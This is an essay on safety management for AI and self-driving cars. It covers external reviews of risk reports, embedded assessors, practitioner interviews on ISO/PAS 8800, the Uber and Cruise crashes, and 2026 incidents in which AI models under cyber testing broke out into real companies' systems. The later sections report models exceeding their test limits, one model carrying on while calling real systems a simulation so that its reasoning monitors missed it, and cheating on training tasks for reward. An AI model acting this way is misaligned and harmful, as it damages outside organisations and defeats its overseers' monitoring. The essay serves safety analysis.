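The developer can treat the text the grading program sees as part of the controlled configuration. Before each run, an automatic check would confirm that this text doesn't include the model's reasoning, and another person would approve any exception. During the run, the team should look for shortcuts in the model's solutions and compare them with the shortcuts the model mentions. If the gap between the two grows, the team should stop the run.

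Deleting the faulty line does not undo a mistake that gets through, because the model has already learned from the penalty. The team also has to re-examine every claim that depends on the model's reasoning and find any later model trained on its output. OpenAI's controls for Astra include monitors that read the model's reasoning, so the same mistake there would have weakened one of the measures that allowed work on Astra to continue.

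### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and are asked to publish their opinion within 30 days. Anthropic describes this as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

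METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

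METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Evidence of this kind is weak by the measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for safety cases, because a dangerous model might have produced nearly the same results as a safe one.

The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because the models lack certain abilities, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's policy allows a safety argument to rest on limited capabilities at first, but calls for stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's criticism suggests that the company should build that evidence now, while a mistake would still do little harm.

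METR saw some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The timing of external review is less satisfactory. Under Anthropic's rules, external reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. METR published its opinion on a claim about July in October. In ISO 26262, the independent assessment comes before release, when it can still prevent the release. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, which would be a considerable improvement.

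### Assessors inside the companies

When outsiders review a finished report, the company still decides what goes into it. Two developers have gone further by letting outside assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

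OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed area to examine. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Like bank examiners, assessors who see a company's daily work can notice a skipped check or an unreported change, such as a grading program with access to the wrong text. But a bank examiner works for a public authority, has legal powers and can stay without the bank's consent, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. An assessor who expects to lose that access may soften a criticism even if the company doesn't edit the report.

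METR also works with both companies, which lets it compare their practices but leaves much of the checking to one organisation. If its methods miss a risk, both companies' safety reports may omit it. The specialists at OpenAI make this less likely, provided their agreed areas together cover the main risks and someone checks for risks that fall between those areas.

Redactions are often justified, since a detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker. Assessors should at least be free to say when a redaction affects their conclusion, as Anthropic already allows its external reviewers to do. Delays are harder to judge from outside. If a report arrives two months late, a frontier developer may already have replaced the model. A carmaker sells the same model for years, so a report delayed that long would still concern most of the cars on the road.

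## Does safety management make AI systems safer in practice?

The best direct evidence on whether safety management prevents accidents comes from transport and other high-risk industries that adopted it before they used much AI. For AI systems, the evidence is mainly interviews with engineers and investigations of a few serious failures.

### Accident rates in older industries

Safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, according to *Safety Management Systems*, a systematic review by Matthew Thomas that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published in December 2012. Regulators in aviation, shipping and rail had recently made such systems compulsory, with little evidence of how they affected safety.

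However, only a few evaluations were of good quality, and they did not show whether any part of an SMS matters more than the rest, so they can't help a carmaker choose between an independent test team and more internal audits. Thomas found clearer evidence that management's commitment and good communication affect attitudes to safety, but better attitudes don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

The bureau concluded that transport organisations investing properly in an SMS "should receive a positive return on safety". That is a confident conclusion to draw from so few evaluations. Six weeks later, *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, asked whether supporters of SMS had "oversold" the concept.

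Good evaluations are scarce partly because accidents are rare. Suppose an SMS prevents one accident in five, and researchers compare equally long periods before and after its introduction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, they would need about 350 accidents in the earlier period, compared with about 47 if the SMS halved the number of accidents. An industry with ten accidents a year would need 35 years of records on each side to detect the 20% reduction, and its equipment, training and rules would also change in that time. A moderate but useful effect could therefore go unproven for decades.

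Companies also don't adopt an SMS at random. Careful managers may introduce one early, in a company that was already safer than its competitors. Other companies introduce one after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. In health care, variation between hospitals is a further problem. Dutch hospitals took part in a national patient-safety programme based on the SMS approach, and some aspects of safety improved, but the hospitals differed widely in how they carried it out and in their results.

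Some of this evidence probably carries over to AI developers. Clear responsibilities and managers who take safety seriously should help with any technology. But a review from 2012 can't show whether a dataset safety analysis would reveal that wheelchair users are missing from a pedestrian detector's training images.

### What practitioners say about ISO/PAS 8800

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, looked at how companies use ISO/PAS 8800. It draws on interviews with 12 practitioners about current practice and then with six others about possible improvements. Eleven of the 18 worked in Sweden. The first group had a median of 25 years' experience, but only four of its members worked in system or functional safety. The others included AI researchers and people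 in business development.

Some participants had read or at least heard of ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations generally had no established procedures for following it, and no law requires them to. The document has 49 mandatory requirements, and a company that meets them all now may have to redo some of the work when the text changes. One participant described "a chicken and egg thing" in which a standard matures through use, but companies hesitate to use an immature one.

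Participants knew ISO 26262 much better, so many of their complaints are about that standard. A functional safety engineer said that programmers fairly often write the software before the systems group does the analyses. By then, a hazard analysis can do little more than describe decisions that other people have already made. Another safety engineer said that teams had left the documentation, and perhaps even the requirements, until the end, and then saw ISO 26262 as an obstacle because it slowed them down.

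An industry researcher was blunter about the difference between the standard and practice: "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." The same participant said that a company can't produce a full safety case for thousands of software updates, and that auditors usually understand this and accept evidence that the company is doing some of the work. This is one person's opinion, but if it is widely true, passing an audit is weak evidence that engineers did the analyses on time.

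The second group rated how much AI tools could help with five clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, and how much of the work they would let the tools do. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld combined the answers as follows:

| Clause | Help from AI tools | Acceptable automation |
|---|---|---|
| 7: safety management, including the safety plan | High | Medium |
| 8: assurance argument | High | Medium |
| 9: safety requirements | Medium | Low |
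| 11: data | High | High |
| 12: verification and validation | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

Agreement was strongest on clause 7, where all six participants expected AI tools to help a lot. This is plausible, because much of a safety plan is routine documentation. A tool could, for example, draft the list of work products or flag four activities that must be reopened when a new camera is added. Participants wanted a person involved under every clause, mainly because an AI tool can't be held responsible for a mistake the way a company or an employee can. A system safety engineer also warned that an AI-written hazard analysis can read well at first glance and still "be bogus". Busy reviewers may find such an analysis harder to reject than an obviously incomplete one.

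The ratings are opinions about tools that nobody tested in a real project. The participants were also judging their interviewers' own diagrams, which may have led them to be more polite. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld have little evidence for their conclusion that planning carries the heaviest compliance workload. Planning scores 12 points, compared with 11 for each of the next four phases. Each score is the sum of five ratings from 1 to 3, so lowering one of planning's ratings by a point would remove the difference.

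The interviews are better evidence, but they show only what people say about their work, because the researchers didn't observe any development or examine any safety documents. People whose job is to argue that a product complies may have made practice sound better than it is, and those who resent the paperwork may have made it sound worse. The study also has no accident data, so it can't show whether companies without procedures for ISO/PAS 8800 build more dangerous cars.

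### Safety work and continuous delivery

Many software teams now use continuous integration, in which programmers merge small changes into a shared version and automatic tests check each one. With continuous delivery, that version is always ready for release, but a person still approves each release. Continuous deployment removes this approval. Many carmakers and suppliers use continuous delivery without continuous deployment, according to the literature that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld reviewed. Keeping the approval helps them meet the ISO 26262 requirement that a named person sign the release.

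Several studies look at where safety work slows development. In interviews reported by Nouri, Berger and Törner in 2022, experts in autonomous driving said that hazard analysis, analysing the impact of changes, safety arguments and testing all took a lot of time, and took longer as systems became more complex. In a 2025 literature review, Nouri and colleagues added that safety engineers and programmers often follow separate workflows. They proposed DevSafeOps, a framework that makes safety activities part of every development cycle. The Chalmers thesis reaches similar conclusions, but Berger was its examiner, so this agreement isn't entirely independent.

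Another study that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite found that updating the safety case for one bug fix could take more than two weeks. A team that releases weekly would then always have a safety case for an older version of the car. To avoid this, the team has to divide the safety case so that after a change it rechecks only the affected claims. Sandgren and Antinyan developed a two-phase method at Volvo Cars for analysing software safety continuously under ISO 26262.

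Such methods probably save the least time for learned components, because most of the claims about detection have to be checked again after the pedestrian detector is retrained. It would make sense to release ordinary software every week and a new detector every few months, except for urgent safety corrections.

### Uber's test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in November 2019.

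The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. It therefore couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed its response for a second, a feature meant to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

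The test driver, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone, and the NTSB gave this as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed three contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of test drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

Some basic safety activities were missing. Any hazard analysis should cover people crossing where there is no crossing, but Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager to insist on this. An important assumption had also changed a few months earlier, when Uber reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which made safety depend more heavily on one person's attention. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

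### The Cruise robotaxi, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the accident in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* using the investigation report that Cruise commissioned. He points out that pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it injured the woman further because the taxi did not detect her underneath. Investigators found no failed hardware or software, so the missed detection was a functional insufficiency of the kind that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 address.

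According to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the robotaxi had several earlier opportunities to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Its software did not recognise that another car was about to hit her in the next lane. It then lost track of her, and when it began to pull over, it no longer took into account that it had just run over someone. Her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras.

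Koopman also identifies precautions that did not require a better detector. After colliding with a pedestrian, the taxi could have waited for a remote employee's confirmation before moving. Cruise could have kept safety drivers in its cars while still developing the technology. Analysts could have arrived at the first precaution by considering where the injured person might be when they analysed the hazards of the pull-over manoeuvre.

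Almost four years earlier, the NTSB had reported that the Uber car's software also failed to keep track of a person at the critical moment. The two failures probably had different technical causes, but a team that used published accidents as input to its hazard analysis would have asked what its own car does when it loses track of someone nearby.

Cruise's response was weak too. The contractors who assisted the taxis remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer this information to regulators. The commissioned investigators blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. Uber had no safety manager, whereas Cruise had people to handle an emergency, but news of the dragging did not reach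 those who needed it.

### AI models that entered real systems, 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into an invented target so the developer can judge how dangerous the model might be. The test is safe only if the model can't reach real targets.

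According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's model got out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access by mistake in tests involving the security company Irregular. Google had a similar case in May, which Kerns reported in September in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Gemini models that Irregular was testing reached the open internet and entered three companies' servers, but reportedly took no information. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for keeping quiet about it for months.

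Three developers were therefore exposed through one supplier. Carmakers can face the same problem when several makes of car contain the same defective part. A developer that assesses its suppliers one by one may not notice that its competitors depend on the same company.

Anthropic has published the most detail. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, affecting three organisations directly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company had properly verified before the tests that the environment was closed, and that nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The model was told that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look for its target.

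Reviewing a sample of the records afterwards was a poor substitute. With six serious runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them. Even a 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so more than three months passed before anyone noticed it. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed.

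The failure happened despite a large effort to improve security. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had begun a major security programme in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But in that programme Anthropic overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies. It had protected its own systems from its models without thinking enough about how a test might endanger someone else's.

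Automated monitors also flagged training tasks in which a model could earn a reward by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the incidents, although it hasn't found a single root cause.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models had described the real systems as part of a simulation. But in September, it wrote that it should not have relied on the models' descriptions. When it replayed parts of the runs with clearer signs that the systems were real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, which its pre-release tests had not revealed at this severity.

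The first diagnosis would have led mainly to better isolated test environments, which would have prevented the incidents but left the models just as reckless. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, is now investigating the incidents independently.

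Regulators are still deciding how to respond. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

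### Does compliance get in the way of engineering?

Critics of safety standards argue that documenting analyses takes time engineers could spend improving the product. The Chalmers interviews give some support to this view. One participant warned of documentation becoming "acrobatically overdone", and another distinguished complying with ISO 26262 from making cars safe. A third said development takes about two years in China and three to four in Europe, though the study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from safety work.

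The more serious criticism is that compliance gives false comfort. If a company claims to follow a standard and an auditor accepts partial evidence, managers may believe that someone has dealt with a risk when nobody has. They may then take risks they would have avoided if they had known how little safety work had been done.

Defenders reply that processes were missing in the major failures, which fits the Uber case well. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) took the same view in a letter about Meta's incident, calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. A source discussing the same incident told CNN (2026) that more capable models need more complex tests, which leave more room for mistakes, and that standards have to rise significantly.

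This defence can become too easy, because after any accident someone can name an activity that would have prevented it and say that it was missing or done badly. Even if a safety team did everything required and the car still hit someone, a defender could name one more activity. The argument is convincing only if the activity was already well known before the accident and would have been a small burden compared with the harm.

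Each failure could have had a perfectly good record behind it. The documents in this table are invented, except where noted below.

| Failure | A document that could have existed | Work that might have interrupted the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | A hazard list that includes people crossing away from marked crossings | Correcting the tracking software, and watching the recordings of test drivers |
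| Cruise | A procedure for pulling over after a collision | Making the taxi wait until a person has checked what it hit |
| Anthropic | A statement that the test environment has no internet access | Trying to connect to the internet from inside before each test |

In Anthropic's case, the instructions to the model contained such a statement, and both companies believed it. A rule that required someone to try the connection and record the result would probably have exposed the mistake, whereas one that required only a signed statement would have added a second false document.

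The critics are therefore right about processes that only require documents, and the defenders are right that some ordinary checks were missing. A safety activity is worth doing if its result can change a decision, so a hazard analysis needs to be finished while the team can still change the design. The functional safety engineer in the Chalmers study who complained about late analyses also wanted managers who understand safety work, because otherwise it "just becomes like showing that we follow this standard on paper". Thomas's finding about management commitment is consistent with this view.

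### Accidents that leave no report

Investigators usually look for weak processes at companies that have had an accident. They rarely examine other companies as closely, so nobody knows how common the same weaknesses are at companies without accidents.

Accident investigations alone can't show whether safety management prevents accidents, because they leave out the companies that had none. Suppose 10 of 100 companies have a serious accident, and investigators find poor safety management at nine of the 10. If it is also poor at 45 of the other 90, one in six poorly managed companies has had an accident, compared with one in 46 well-managed ones. But if it is poor at 81 of the other 90, the rate is one in 10 for both groups, and safety management has made no difference. The investigation reports would be the same in both cases. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a skipped check seems much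 more important once people know what it would have found.

The three failures therefore can't show how many accidents safety management prevents, or whether a company benefits more from an audit than from another test engineer. They are better evidence of how particular failures happen. The Uber and Cruise cases show that a company can't leave safety to the driving software and correct its weaknesses as they appear, since both cars failed in situations that someone could have identified in advance by asking a simple question.

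The Anthropic case gives slightly stronger evidence because the company could test its safeguards on the recorded incidents. Its new monitors that can block an action before the model carries it out reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Either kind would satisfy a checklist that only required "monitoring". However, Anthropic designed and tested the monitors after it knew what to look for, so they may do worse on the next incident.

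AI developers also have an advantage over carmakers because they can keep a transcript of every test, including those where nothing went wrong, while most uneventful car journeys leave no detailed record. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. With that many records, a developer could add a new check to a random half of its tests and compare how often models attempt something outside their permitted limits in each half. Every test would still need a properly closed environment, and the developer would have to know where all its transcripts are, which Anthropic did not when it began its search in July.
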